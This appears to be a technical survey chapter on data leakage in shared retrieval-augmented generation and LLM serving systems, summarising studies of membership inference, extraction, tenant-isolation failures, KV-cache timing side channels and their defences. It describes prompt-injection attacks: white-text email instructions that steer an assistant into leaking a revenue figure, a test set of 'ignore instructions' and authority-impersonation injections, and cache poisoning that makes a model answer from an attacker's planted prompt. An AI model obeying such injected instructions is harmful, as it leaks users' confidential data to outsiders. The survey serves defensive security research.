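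Separate indexes remove the ranking leak but cost more. Wang and colleagues propose taking word frequencies from public text instead. When they ranked about 530,000 documents using frequencies from the emails of the energy company Enron, the results were almost as relevant as with the documents' own frequencies. They tested only English prose, so the method may work less well for code.

Search providers have been slow to fix the leak. Espiritu and Cash say there is no evidence that GitHub fixed it after the 2017 attack. Elastic's *Security limitations*, part of the Elasticsearch documentation, says that relevance scores ignore document permissions and that a restricted user can "count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term".

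### Colleagues as outsiders

Burnat's same-tenant figure assumes that the service scores every Acme employee's query against all of Acme's index. Many companies restrict some files further. Suppose only Acme's directors may read the closure memo. If the service applies this rule before scoring, the memo has no effect on an Acme engineer's results, even though the engineer passes the tenant check. The leakage about the memo is then zero, as it is for a Birch employee.

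Queries must therefore be counted separately for each document, with m as the number of queries for which the service scores that document. For ten colluding engineers, m is zero for the memo. If a director joins them, the coalition gains an account that can find the memo, but the director could just as easily tell them what it says. The √k result matters most when a service scores a document for accounts that aren't permitted to read it.

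Colluding colleagues combine their permissions, so one member with broad rights can give the group more access than many members with narrow rights. Mistakes in the permissions can also widen access. For example, if someone accidentally shares the memo with all staff, every engineer becomes an insider for it.

Han et al. call an index pure for a role if that role may read everything in it. Searching a pure index protects restricted files from colleagues just as separate indexes protect Acme from Birch. In a mixed index, timing and ranking also leak information between colleagues. Espiritu and Cash give the example of data scientists who may query a health database directly but see only their own projects. Such an insider can write more revealing queries than a customer limited to a search box.

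### Permission from every participant

An external attacker may not need an account. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper by Microsoft researchers, describes an attacker, Bob, who can only send emails to Alice. Bob asks her to suggest a day for a meeting and hides an instruction for her AI assistant in the email, for example as white text on a white background. The instruction is to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her files, finds a revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply.

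The assistant searched on Alice's behalf and she is allowed to read the figure, so the access check has not failed. Burnat's result of zero for external attackers covers only what their own accounts receive, so it does not apply to a reply that Alice sends.

The researchers argue that the assistant cannot reliably recognise Bob's instruction as an attack, because Alice's manager might make the same request for a good reason. The two requests differ in who will receive the answer. Filters that look for suspicious instructions miss some of them, and a filter on the reply has little chance of recognising 7 May as a revenue figure. The researchers therefore want the system to check every participant's permissions. If Bob may not read a document, the system must either get Alice's explicit consent or, if it sends emails without her review, leave the document out.

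Under this rule, the assistant can use only documents that every participant is allowed to read. This blocks Bob's attack but could be inconvenient. An outsider is allowed to read almost none of Acme's files, so Alice would have to approve documents for many ordinary replies, and she might start approving them without looking. The rule also can't stop colleagues from querying the system separately and comparing answers later, so together they can reach any document that at least one of them is allowed to read.

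The Microsoft researchers say that their design "provably protects confidentiality". This guarantee depends on permissions being correct, and the researchers acknowledge that permissions can be wrong or out of date. The guarantee covers only the content that reaches the model, so a service could meet it by filtering documents after scoring them and still leak information through its rankings.

The researchers apply the same principle to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. An employee may use the resulting model only if they may read every private document in its training data. If Acme wants a model for all staff, it can train only on files that all staff may read. Adding the closure memo would restrict the model to the directors. Copilot Tuning, Microsoft's product for training models on company data, uses a version of this method. It looks for a large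 set of documents and a large set of users who may read all of them.

The argument also applies between tenants. If a provider trained its shared embedder or generator on Acme's documents, the memo could affect Birch's results even though Birch's queries never reached Acme's index.

### Formal attacker types

Some taxonomies organise attacks by where they occur. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) maps them to stages of the pipeline and to types of deployment, such as central servers or a user's own device. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) draws on 43 publications to connect attacks to weaknesses and risks, and finds that threats are concentrated at the point where documents enter the system. Organising attacks by location helps an engineer decide where to put a defence, but it doesn't distinguish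 an Acme employee from a Birch employee when both attack at the retrieval stage, even though their chances of success are very different.

Arzanipour and colleagues also classify attackers, but they use the word "insider" differently. Their insider can see the model's internals, such as its weights or the stored vectors, while an observer sees only its answers. An Acme director who types questions into the service is therefore an observer. An engineer at the provider who can inspect the model is an insider, even without permission to open any of Acme's files.

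Their membership game also assumes same-index access for all four attacker types. The referee always runs the attacker's query on the knowledge base that may contain the document, so an attack that succeeds in the game would work for a Birch employee only if the tenant check failed. To distinguish the three attackers, the game would have to specify each account's tenant and choose the index accordingly. It would also have to let k accounts pool their answers, whereas the published version allows the attacker one query and one answer.

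Arzanipour and colleagues also state that a retriever with (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits the attacker's advantage to δ, but the limit depends on ε too. The advantage is the difference between how often the attacker says the document is present when it is and when it isn't. Under the standard bound that Burnat uses, the advantage can reach 46 percentage points at ε = 1, even if δ is one in a million.

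## Laboratory tests of retrieval by insiders and outsiders

Burnat tested the √k rule with simulated coalitions of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 accounts that could all query the same index. The tests ran on a local program, not a commercial service. Other researchers have attacked RAG systems that add no noise, usually with a single account, and a few have measured what outsiders retrieve with the tenant check on and off.

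### Up to twenty insiders against a noisy index

The simplest test runs the averaging attack on noisy scores without a document search. It uses 10,000 probes per account and a gap of 1 between the true scores of the target and its replacement. With ε = 4 per account, the AUC rose from 0.531 for one account to 0.638 for twenty. At ε = 2, it rose from 0.522 to 0.576, and at ε = 1 it stayed below 0.535.

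The theory predicts these values with the formula

`AUC = Φ( √(kn) · Δ / (√2 · σ) )`

where Δ is the score gap. All 15 results, for five coalition sizes at three values of ε, fell within two standard errors of the prediction. This is weak evidence about real services. The program averages bell-curve noise and the formula describes the average of bell-curve noise, so a mismatch would mainly have indicated a programming error.

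The scores of real documents usually differ by less than 1. Burnat repeated the test with a trained embedder and 50 paragraphs of general knowledge. The target was about the Earth's orbit, its replacement was about the Renaissance, and their scores differed by 0.41. At ε = 4, twenty accounts reached an AUC of 0.575. Ten random pairs of paragraphs gave values between 0.558 and 0.581.

An Acme employee sees documents but not scores, so Burnat also tested lists of results. The index held 50 background documents plus either the target or its replacement. The service added noise to every score and returned the top five documents. Each account sent 200 queries, and the coalition counted how often the target appeared. At ε = 16, the AUC rose from 0.598 for one account to 0.814 for twenty. At ε = 4, it reached only 0.611 for twenty accounts. A guarantee of ε = 16 is even weaker than one of ε = 10,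 which already rules out almost nothing.

At ε = 16 the calibrated noise has a standard deviation of about 29, so the order of the results in these lists is close to random. Over the 4,000 queries of twenty accounts, the target should appear about 416 times and a replacement about 392 times, and each count typically varies by about 19 by chance. This difference corresponds to an AUC of 0.82, close to the measured value.

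Between one account and twenty, the AUC's margin above 0.5 grew 3.2-fold, whereas the √k rule predicts 4.5-fold. Burnat attributes the shortfall to the information lost when users see a list instead of scores. Much of it probably arises because an AUC can't exceed 1 and so grows more slowly as it rises. With the same settings, the formula for raw scores gives AUCs of 0.635 for one account and 0.939 for twenty, so the margin above 0.5 also grows 3.2-fold.

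### The same attack on a million passages

The largest test used a million passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web text. The service searched them with HNSW, a common method that finds close matches without comparing the query to every vector. The scores of the target and its replacement differed by 0.133. Burnat measured what the attackers could see and, for reference, the average of the service's internal noisy scores, which no user could see.

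| Test | What the attack uses | ε per account | AUC, 1 account | AUC, 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, score gap 1 | Noisy scores | 4 | 0.531 | 0.638 |
| About 50 documents | Top-five lists | 16 | 0.598 | 0.814 |
| A million passages | Top-five lists | 16 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| A million passages | Internal noisy scores | 16 | 0.508 | 0.582 |

The last two rows differ because a list discards most of the information in the scores. Each of the 4,000 internal scores shifts slightly when the target is present, and averaging makes the shift easier to detect. A list shows only whether the passage reached the top five. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 29 to a million scores, any one passage reaches the top five about five times in a million queries. In 4,000 queries, it would appear 0.02 times on average, whether it is the target or the replacement, so the attackers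 would nearly always see zero appearances in both cases.

By this reasoning the AUC should be almost exactly 0.5, so 0.539 is slightly too high. HNSW produces a shortlist, probably of about 128 passages here. If the service added noise only to the shortlist, the same calculation gives an AUC of about 0.54. Burnat does not say where the noise was added. Adding it only to the shortlist would break the privacy guarantee, which requires noise to be added before any selection. The attack would be easy if the replacement were too unlike the probe to make the shortlist, because it would then never appear. In this test, though, the replacement was similar enough to the target that it probably made the shortlist too.

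Burnat concludes that large services are harder to attack through result lists than the theory for scores implies. That conclusion applies only to services with so much noise that honest employees can't use the search either. In a service without noise, the target would normally be at the top of the list after one query.

### One insider and no noise

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs one account and 30 ordinary questions to infer whether a service holds a particular document. The attacker already has a copy. A language model writes a short summary of the document and 30 yes-or-no questions that it answers, and another model answers them from the copy. The attacker puts the summary in front of each question, so that the search finds the document, and compares the service's answers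 with the correct ones. For Acme's memo, a query might be "I have a question about next year's plant closures. Will the packaging line move to another site?"

Each correct answer raises the score and each "I don't know" lowers it, because a system that has the document should seldom give that answer. The researchers tested three collections of scientific and medical texts, with about 3,500 to 116,000 documents, and four small language models. The AUC was between 0.927 and 0.995, and testing a document cost less than two cents. A commercial filter for malicious prompts flagged 5% of the attack's questions and 13% of ordinary medical questions, so using it to block the attack would inconvenience honest users more than the attacker.

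These AUCs come from tests in which half the documents were in the index. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attack detects 26 to 91% of the documents in the index, depending on the collection and the model. If an attacker tested 1,000 documents, ten of which were in the index, the attack would correctly report three to nine of those ten and wrongly report about ten others. For an employee with a single leaked memo, the initial chance that it is in the index may be higher than the 1% in this example. The attack might also work better on a private memo than on these published texts, because the language models could sometimes answer questions about published texts without the document.

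*DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needs only two queries to test whether a document is in the index. The attacker pastes in the text and asks whether it is right, then replaces a few words with their opposites and asks again. If the index contains the document, the answer tends to change from yes to no. If the index contains only similar documents, the answer usually stays the same.

The best result, an AUC of 0.974, came when the attacker could see the probability the model gave to "yes" and had a sample of documents from the index. With only the text of the answers, the attack was right 61 to 80% of the time across five RAG designs and two medical datasets. Gao and colleagues also tested the attack on their own isolated copies of Dify and MaxKB, two platforms for building RAG applications, and got AUCs of 0.633 and 0.744. The lower figures are closer to what an ordinary employee could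 expect from this attack.

Defences also affect the two attacks differently. When the service reworded each question before the search, the AUC of Gao and colleagues' attack fell from 0.753 to 0.560, because the attack depends on a few exact words. Naseh and colleagues obtained their main results with rewording switched on. Turning the retrieved documents into short statements of who is related to what reduced the AUC of the attack in *DCMI* to 0.518. That defence could fail against questions about the document's facts, because the statements are meant to preserve those facts.

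One insider with 30 questions did better against services without noise than twenty insiders with 4,000 queries did at ε = 16. The noise in a service therefore appears to matter far more than the number of accounts, although the datasets and models are too different for an exact comparison with Burnat's tests.

### Copying documents out of the index

Membership attacks require a candidate document, whereas extraction attacks recover text the attacker has never seen. *LeakDojo* (2026) uses two measures for them. The first is coverage:

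`coverage = different passages retrieved / (K × N)`

where N is the number of queries and K the number of passages retrieved for each. The second is the share of queries whose answer repeats more than half of a retrieved passage's words in their original order. An attack needs both, because a passage that the model retrieves but does not repeat stays hidden, and repeating the same passage adds nothing.

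With K = 5, one account with 10,000 queries can retrieve at most 50,000 different passages, and ten such accounts can retrieve at most 500,000. This maximum rises in proportion to the number of accounts, not to its square root as in the averaging attack.

Attackers extract much less than they could because their questions often retrieve the same passages. The attack in *Connect the Dots* (2026) keeps a map of the people, products and problems found so far and aims each new question at a gap in it. It covered more of the store than attacks that followed up on the last answer or reused keywords. Colluding employees could share such a map and divide up the gaps, although the researchers tested only a single attacker.

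Some RAG systems store facts as a graph of entities and the relations between them. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that these systems may leak less of the original text, but that their entities and relations are much easier to extract. For Acme's memo, this could be just as harmful as leaking the text, since the secret is the link between a plant and a closing date.

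Insiders can sometimes fetch records directly, without inference or extraction. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a memory service that divides one customer's AI agents into groups with separate records. A caller who had the customer's key and the record numbers could fetch all 164 records tested, despite the internal restrictions. An agent without permission to read across groups also fetched another group's record. The missing check was inside the tenant, not at the tenant boundary. A fix on the server followed the next day.

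### Outsiders with the tenant check removed

Burnat also ran the top-five test with accounts labeled external, assuming they had access to the same index as insiders. With twenty accounts at ε = 16, the AUC was 0.810 for outsiders and 0.811 for insiders. Over all 15 combinations of ε and coalition size, the two AUCs never differed by more than 0.022, which is within the range of chance.

The two set-ups differ only in the labels, and the scoring step does not use labels once the tenant check is removed. The agreement therefore confirms that the program behaves as assumed in the proof, but it is not independent evidence about outsiders. An earlier run of the same insider test gave 0.814, so the results of the two insider runs differed more than the insider and outsider results did.

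The test also gives both groups the target's exact vector. A real insider might have a copy of the closure memo or at least know how Acme's managers write, but someone with resold accounts would first have to guess what to look for. An outsider could therefore be less successful than the simulation suggests, even after the tenant check fails. Burnat presents the result as an upper bound on the damage after such a failure and does not apply it to ordinary external attackers.

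### Outsiders with the check on and off

Arceo and Narsing tested the same outsiders with and without a working tenant check. Their main measure is the cross-tenant leakage rate, the share of probes that return at least one passage from a tenant the user does not belong to. A passage counts if the search returns it, even if the model doesn't repeat it.

Besides the 300 plain probes across three invented tenants, the researchers sent 90 prompt injections, which are inputs written to make an AI system break its rules. Some were commands to ignore the system's instructions, and others were worded as if they came from someone with more authority or from a debugging session. The researchers ran both sets with the coordinating program on the user's machine (client-side) and with it on the provider's server (server-side).

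| Coordinating program | Tenant check | Plain probes that leaked | Injections that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side | Off | 98–100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Server-side | Off | 98–100% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Client-side | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server-side | On | 0% | 0 of 90 |

Without the access check, a plain question worked better as an attack than an injection did. The injections leaked passages because those passages matched the query, and the extra commands may have made the queries less similar to the documents. With the check on, another tenant's passages never reached the model, so an injection could not make the model reveal them.

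People can also come across another tenant's documents by accident. In a separate benchmark, Arceo and Narsing used artificial vectors that were very similar across tenants. Without a check, 52% of the queries returned something from another tenant.

The zeros depend on the system matching each user to the right tenant. The test used a simple stand-in for a login system, which matched every token correctly. If a service matched a Birch token to Acme, the same check would let Acme's documents through to the Birch user. Thousands more probes with correctly matched tokens would not reveal that fault.

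### Client-side and server-side enforcement

The client-side set-up leaked nothing with the check on because the test client always called the search function that applied it. But Birch controls the software on its own machines. If the service also offers an unchecked search function, an attacker at Birch can change the client to call it, and the leakage should return to nearly 100%. Arceo and Narsing infer this from the design and did not test a modified client.

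Server-side coordination lets users choose what to ask but not how the search runs. It added about three seconds to each request. At 25 simultaneous requests, the client-side version handled roughly twice as many requests per second. Displaying the answer as the model writes it, which the test did not do, would make part of the delay less noticeable.

A provider can leave some work on the client. Arceo and Narsing expect mixed designs, in which the server checks permissions and the client keeps tasks that need a quick response. Every search function on the server must check permissions, whichever program calls it, but the server cannot control tools that run on the user's machine.

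### A separate model for each tenant

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that gives each tenant its own model instance and document store. The tenants are the personnel, finance and research departments of one organisation. Attackers in one department ask its model for another department's secrets, such as salaries or an algorithm.

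They also use the name "cross-tenant leakage rate", but they count answers instead of retrieved passages. For each attacking tenant a and victim tenant v,

`leakage(a, v) = answers that reveal v's information / prompts from a about v`

and the overall rate is the average over all six pairs. By this measure, a system would score zero if the model received a forbidden passage but did not reveal it. Arceo and Narsing would count that as a leak, so the same system could get different scores in the two studies.

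No prompt succeeded, though Zhang and colleagues don't say how many they tried. This is unsurprising, because the finance department's model had no access to salary records. The test could have detected a serious setup mistake, such as two departments connected to one store. The researchers didn't compare the results with those from a shared system, so it is unclear whether the same prompts would have succeeded there.

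This test covers only attackers who type prompts. In tests that bypassed the model, Zhang and colleagues made 35 attempts to get into tenants' databases by guessing or stealing passwords, and two succeeded. Of 20 log entries visible to a tenant, two contained leaked data. The researchers combine these tests into a defence success rate of 92%. That figure depends on their choice of passwords and logging settings, so it is weak evidence about other installations. The tests do show that a system can leak data even if every prompt attack on it fails.

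### What small invented tenants can show

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) tested one flaw on three collections, which helps show which results carry over to other data. The systems first search by vector and then follow links in a graph of names. Suppose a Birch document and Acme's closure memo both mention the same removal company. The vector search correctly returns only the Birch document. The system then follows the link to the company's entry, which belongs to no tenant, and from there to every passage that mentions the company, including the memo. The systems checked tenant permissions during the vector search but not when following links.

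In a test on 1,000 invented documents divided among four tenants, 95% of 500 queries brought in at least one item the user was not permitted to see. The average was 16 to 19 such items per query. The share of such queries was 69.5% for 50,000 Enron emails, with departments as tenants, and 8.5% for annual reports from 20 companies, with business sectors as tenants. These figures include items in the user's own tenant that required a higher clearance. The attacker needed only a legitimate account and ordinary questions. When Thornton added a permission check at every step through the graph, the share fell to zero in all three collections.

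The leakage rate without a check therefore depends heavily on the collection. Thornton put 15 shared names into the invented documents, while the annual reports had fewer connections. Arceo and Narsing also gave their tenants overlapping topics, and they aimed the probes at other tenants' documents, so their 98 to 100% can't be used to predict how often Birch's ordinary questions would return Acme's files.

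Results showing no leakage under access control carry over better to large services, because a rule that excludes every passage with another tenant's label works the same way on 300 documents as on 300 million, as long as the labels are right and every route to the documents applies the rule. Small tests are also good at finding a route without a check, since a single leaked passage reveals it. They cannot measure how often real providers leave such a route open or how many labels become wrong as staff move and customers merge.

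Results that depend on ranking may change with the size of the store. The AUC for twenty insiders who saw top-five lists was 0.814 with about 50 documents but 0.539 with a million passages. Arceo and Narsing's filter, applied after the search, lost relevant passages only in larger stores, so a provider that tested it on 100 documents would have missed the problem.

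## Laboratory tests of shared caches and batches

Acme's closure memo goes into prompts for a language model that Birch also uses. If the server reuses its stored computation from such a prompt for a Birch request, Birch gets a faster reply and can learn something about Acme's prompt from the time saved. This can happen even if the tenant check never fails.

### How a reused prefix confirms a guess

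A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes anything, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in the prompt and stores them in the KV cache. A token's keys and values depend on that token and every token before it, so two prompts can share them only up to the first token where the prompts differ. "Summarise this memo for the board" and "Summarise this memo for the staff" can share them for the first five words. Neither prompt can share any with "Please summarise this memo for the board", because it starts with a different word.

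When a new prompt begins like a stored one, the server skips the work for the shared part (a cache hit), and the first word of the answer arrives sooner. Sun and Xiao measured a saving of 68 milliseconds for a shared opening of 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for one of 4,096 (*Where the Savings Go*, 2026). An attacker can therefore send a guess and time the reply. A fast reply means somebody has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

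The difference is not always large enough to measure. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that it grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs and busier servers. It was negligible with a model of half a billion parameters.

In a RAG service, the prompt usually contains a standard instruction, the retrieved passages and the question. If the passages come right after the instruction, someone who knows the instruction and has a copy of a passage can test whether another user's prompt included it. Sun and Xiao tried this on the default set-up of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG applications, with 48 Wikipedia articles split into 429 passages. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the service had ranked first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on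 an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

This is membership inference without access to the index, though it reveals less than a query to the index would. A hit shows only that someone who shares the cache used the passage recently, and a memo nobody has asked about produces no hit. The attacker must also control the prompt from its first token, which is easier through a direct connection to the model than through a search box.

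### Rebuilding an unknown prompt

An attacker without a copy of the text can reconstruct it piece by piece. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this attack PromptPeek. The attacker uses a language model on their own machine to generate likely next tokens, tests them against the shared cache, and adds each correct guess to the known text.

PromptPeek relies on the order of the replies instead of their exact timing. SGLang, the serving program in the test, prioritized waiting requests with the longest match in the cache, so the reply to a correct guess came before the replies to wrong ones. The researchers ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one GPU. They assumed the attacker knew the server's scheduling rules and how the model splits text into tokens, and they used the same model to propose the guesses.

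The headline success rates are 95% for an attacker with no prior knowledge and 99% for one who knows the template, the fixed text around the user's own words. For an attacker who knows the user's words and wants the template, the rate is 98%. All three rates count partly recovered prompts as successes. Counting only complete recoveries, prior knowledge matters much more:

| Prompts tested | Whole prompt recovered, nothing known | Average guesses | User's words recovered, template known | Average guesses |
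|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in templates from a marketplace | 31% | 4,843 | 94% | 3,115 |
| 153 role-play prompts | 78% | 1,502 | 99% | 1,234 |
| 1,000 instructions | 90% | 2,183 | 99.7% | 948 |

The number of guesses per token varied widely around the average. Most tokens took fewer than ten, but "Frank", the start of "Frankish", took 4,093 for an attacker without context and 24 for one with some. In a template for diet advice, an attacker could recover the user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. A code name such as Larkspur would probably stop an attacker from reconstructing Acme's prompt, although someone who already suspected the name could still confirm it.

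The test conditions favoured the attacker. The results in the table come from a server with only one other user. In a separate test with more traffic, the attack recovered prompts of about the same length with up to about 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. With more users, new prompts pushed the victim's prompts out of GPU memory too soon. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud, where the attacker's request may go to a different GPU from the victim's.

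All three attackers can use PromptPeek if their requests reach the victim's cache. An Acme colleague is best placed, because colleagues often use the same templates, and knowing the template also helps the attacker tell whose prompt it is. An attacker with several accounts needs just as many guesses but can split them between accounts. With a hundred accounts, 4,843 guesses come to about 48 each, which no ordinary rate limit would stop, and the attacker might finish before the prompt leaves the cache.

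### Reading a hit from the requests behind it

As Pennas and colleagues' finding about busy servers suggests, heavy traffic hides cache hits from an attacker who times only the reply to the guess. But a server works through its queue in steps, each with a fixed limit on the number of tokens. A hit removes work from the queue, so every request behind the guess moves forward by the same amount. In Sun and Xiao's attack, the attacker surrounds the guess with its own short requests and counts the steps in which they finish, without using the reply to the guess.

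The researchers measured the attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones. An advantage of 0 means the attack is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. They replayed a public record of production traffic on a single GPU running vLLM, another widely used serving program. With the server at up to half of its capacity, one guess gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens (about 200 words) or more. Timing the reply to the guess instead gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity.

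False alarms were rare, at one in 782 tests of texts that were not in the cache, but they still matter to an attacker who tries many candidates. The researchers conservatively estimate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14% of the time if only one in 1,000 is.

A provider with several GPUs can weaken the attack by having them take requests in turn. With four GPUs, a single guess at a 1,024-token text then had an advantage of at most 0.11, though sending one guess to each GPU raised it to between 0.34 and 0.41. Taking turns also makes honest customers miss the cached text just as often, so many providers prefer to send similar prompts to the same GPU. With that routing, the advantage was 0.60 to 0.71 for a 1,024-token text and at least 0.90 for a 4,096-token text.

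Unlike in Burnat's averaging attack, repeating a guess adds little here, because the first attempt caches the guessed text and later attempts would find the attacker's own copy. Extra accounts can still help, because one reading under load takes 20 to 176 requests sent almost at once. A provider that enforces its limits per second might block such a burst from one account but let it through from several.

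### Changing other people's answers

A shared cache can also carry the attacker's text to the victim. *Cache Me, Catch You*, a 2026 conference paper by Wu, Ying and colleagues, demonstrates an attack that changes other users' answers rather than reading their prompts.

To find a stored prefix quickly, the server computes a short key from its text. The version of vLLM in the test used a fast method that can give two different texts the same key, so an attacker could construct a malicious text whose key matched that of a harmless one. If the server had already stored its work on the malicious text, it would reuse that work when the harmless text arrived, and the model would answer as if it had read the attacker's instructions. The obvious target is the system prompt, the standing instruction that an application puts before every user's question, because one false entry affects everyone who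 shares the cache.

Finding a matching text took about 30 minutes on two processor cores, and the server used the false entry in every attempt. However, the attacker has to know the system prompt and store the false entry when the genuine one is not in the cache. The timing is difficult on a busy service because ordinary requests keep the genuine entry in use.

A semantic cache is easier to poison. It stores finished answers and reuses one whenever a new question has a similar enough vector, so the model does not run. An attacker asks a question that resembles a common one but draws out a harmful or misleading answer, and people who later ask the common question receive that answer. In tests on GPTCache, a popular semantic cache, 75% of attempts returned the poisoned answer at a similarity threshold of 0.8. RAG can increase the risk if the cache compares questions together with their retrieved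 passages, because two rather different questions can look alike when most of the text is the same.

Sharing a semantic cache between tenants would also let users get around the document check without measuring response times. If the cache held the answer to an Acme director's question about plant closures, a Birch employee who asked a similar question could receive that answer word for word.

By publication, vLLM, GPTCache and another serving program, AIBrix, had adopted fixes the researchers proposed, so the 100% result describes an old version of vLLM. Better keys solve the problem for prefix caches but can't solve it for semantic caches, which are meant to match questions that are not identical. For semantic caches, Wu, Ying and colleagues suggest better embedders and a language model that screens the entries.

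An attacker needs only one account to poison a cache, but with more accounts they can plant more versions of a question and affect more users. Any of the three attackers can do this if all customers share a cache. Only the victim's colleagues can if each organisation has its own cache, and no one can if each user has their own.

The tested version of vLLM identified a picture by its pixel data and ignored its dimensions, so a harmful picture could have the same cache key as a harmless one. A company's automated moderator might then reuse its work on the harmless picture and approve the harmful one. Both pictures enter the cache through the company's own system, so an outsider needs no account, and separating customers' caches doesn't prevent the attack.

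### Sharing a batch with the victim

An older attack works only if the attacker's text and the victim's are in the same batch. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In one version of this design, each expert selects a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so tokens from different customers compete for places. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona et al., 2024) showed that an attacker's token can tie with an identical token of the victim's, and that how the software breaks the tie can affect the attacker's output. The attack recovered whole prompts from a two-layer version of Mixtral, with about 100 queries per token on average.

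Any of the three attackers could try this with an account whose requests the server batches with the victim's. More accounts would allow more queries and perhaps provide more places in the batch. Separate caches would not help, because the leak occurs while the model is running. The provider would have to process each tenant's or each user's requests in separate batches, or choose a model in which one customer's tokens don't displace another's. Most well-known mixture-of-experts models select experts for each token separately, which removes the competition between tokens that the attack used.

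The newer attacks are more practical because they can start after the victim's request has finished. Sun and Xiao's attack also worked on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, with an advantage of at least 0.948 at up to half of capacity. Batches may still be a weak point, because vLLM doesn't yet guarantee that a reply is independent of the other requests in its batch. Sun and Xiao need that guarantee for their proof that a cache can hide its hits completely, but they present no attack that exploits its absence.

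### Caches for everyone, for one organisation or for one account

The next table shows who can test guesses about Acme's prompts through a prefix cache, assuming that every account belongs to one person.

| Who shares a cache | Same-tenant attacker | Cross-tenant attacker | External attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with any working account |
| All accounts in one organisation | Yes | No | No |
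| Nobody; each account has its own | No | No | No |

Large providers now usually confine a cache to an organisation, a workspace or an account. Separating caches by organisation protects Acme from Birch, but it doesn't protect Acme's staff from each other. For example, an engineer whose searches can't reach the directors' closure memo may still have obtained a copy some other way, and can then use the company's shared cache to find out whether the directors have been asking about it.

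Even the last row depends on what counts as an account. Some resellers serve many clients through one account with the provider, and Sun and Xiao report seeing such resellers merge their clients' identities. If Acme bought access from such a reseller, an external attacker could become a client of the same reseller and share Acme's cache, even though the provider kept all accounts correctly separated.

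### What separation costs

Providers can separate caches with a salt, an extra value that goes into the key of a prompt's first block. Each later key depends on the one before it, so the keys of two users with different salts never match, even if their prompts are identical. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) ties the salt to the user's login and reports that, when the parts of its defence were removed one by one, the salt was both necessary and sufficient.

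Giving each user a separate cache makes the server repeat work and store the same text many times. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared separate caches with one shared cache. With separate caches, the time to the first token was 2 to 9% longer for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 8 to 39% longer for the 70-billion version. For DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations, it more than doubled. The slowdown depends on how often different users' prompts begin with the same text. In three collections of prompts, the share that the server could reuse between users ranged from 9 to 63%.

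Several designs try to keep most of the speed of a shared cache by separating only some of the text. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache entry as private. It then uses fixed rules and language models to check the entry for personal information in the background, and shares it only if they find none. CacheSolidarity records who first stored each piece of text, regardless of what the text means. Once a second user has reused an opening, CacheSolidarity marks that opening, and from then on other users can't reuse what the owner wrote after it.

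*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that counts how many new continuations people try after a sensitive opening. If there are too many, the system delays replies so that cache hits look like misses.

| Defence | Measured protection | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | No hits between users | 50% longer than full sharing for Qwen-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1, in long conversations |
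| SafeKV | The attacker could not tell hits from misses in over 94% of test periods | 12% and 34% longer for the same two models |
| CacheSolidarity | 96.1% of prompts | Within 5 to 10% of full sharing on average; up to 30% shorter than with separate caches |
| Mirage | Three published attacks did little better than guessing | Unchanged until the count runs out, then like a miss |

The protection percentages measure different things, so they do not show which defence is best. Pennas and colleagues compared CacheSolidarity directly with SafeKV, using their own reconstruction of SafeKV because its code was not public. The reconstruction protected 96.95% of the prompts, slightly more than CacheSolidarity, but it was slower, partly because the model that checks for personal information used the same GPU. SafeKV missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". CacheSolidarity fails when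 the secret is at the very start of a prompt or when the attacker's first guess is right.

### Detectors against a coalition

A limit on each account's requests does little against an attacker with many accounts, and neither does a detector that looks for one suspicious user. SafeKV has a more careful safeguard for entries that it shared by mistake. For each entry, it computes

`reuse diversity ratio = number of different users / number of hits`

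If one account makes 100 guesses that all use the same cached opening, the ratio is 0.01. If 100 accounts make one guess each, it is 1. Chu and colleagues describe two opposite rules for using this ratio. In one passage, the system makes an entry private again when the ratio stays low, which would catch only the single account. In another, it does so when an entry that had only one user suddenly shows a high ratio, which would catch only the group of 100.

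In their test, which used a falling ratio, the attack's AUC dropped to about 0.5 once the safeguard reacted. They assume that an attacker may have any number of accounts, but they report no test that varies the number. A system could apply both rules, but a coalition of moderate size might produce a ratio between the two thresholds.

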